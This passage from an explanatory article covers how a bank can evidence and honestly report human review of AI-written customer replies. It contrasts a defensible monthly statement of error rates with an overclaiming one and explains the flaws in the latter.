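A small sample can test whether reviews took place as planned. If the bank checks 60 random flagged replies and finds that a reviewer opened every one before it was sent, the upper bound on the share of flagged replies sent without review is just under 5%. That result belongs under operation, because the reviewers could still have missed every error in those 60 replies.

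An approval record should show what information the reviewer had. For a reply about fees, software could save the version of the price list on the reviewer's screen. The article on Mondaq sensibly adds that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk. A few automatic entries are enough for a question about branch hours, but the file for a hardship decision should show what the reviewer considered and why they reached that decision.

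The file should also keep the bad results. If it contains only the months when the error rate was within tolerance, nobody can tell whether the bank acted when the rate was too high.

### Two statements for the bank

Based on the example, the bank could defend this statement:

> In October, our AI system wrote 100,000 replies to general questions from customers. Staff read 5,000 of these before we sent them and corrected 480 that contained a material error. Nobody read the other 95,000 before we sent them. Staff later read a random 1,000 of those and found 4 material errors. Our tests suggest that reviewers catch about 80% of errors. Allowing for this, we estimate that about 0.5% of the 95,000 replies were wrong, though we don't know which ones, and we are 95% confident that the figure was no higher than 1.5%. Some replies that staff approved will also have contained errors. If you are unsure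 about a reply, you can ask us to have a person check it. These figures do not cover decisions about hardship relief.

This version overclaims:

> All our AI-written replies are subject to human oversight. In October, our reviewers confirmed that 99.6% of them were accurate and fully compliant.

The first sentence of the second statement might be true if it means that people supervise the system, but most customers would take it to mean that somebody had read their reply. "Confirmed" is false for the 94,000 replies nobody read. The 99.6% is the share of randomly sampled replies in which reviewers reported no error. It doesn't account for errors they missed or for sampling uncertainty, and it excludes the flagged replies, where errors were far more common. "Fully compliant" could also refer to required reviews or to supervision, but the bank has measured only the content of the replies.

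The defensible statement is longer and less flattering, so the marketing department will want to shorten it. An honest short version might be: "Staff check some replies before we send them and a random sample afterwards. If you're unsure about yours, ask us to check it."

Neither monthly statement answers a customer's question about one reply. The bank should look up the facts and write something like: "We have no record that anyone checked this reply before we sent it. We have now checked it, and the fee we gave you was wrong. The correct fee is $12."
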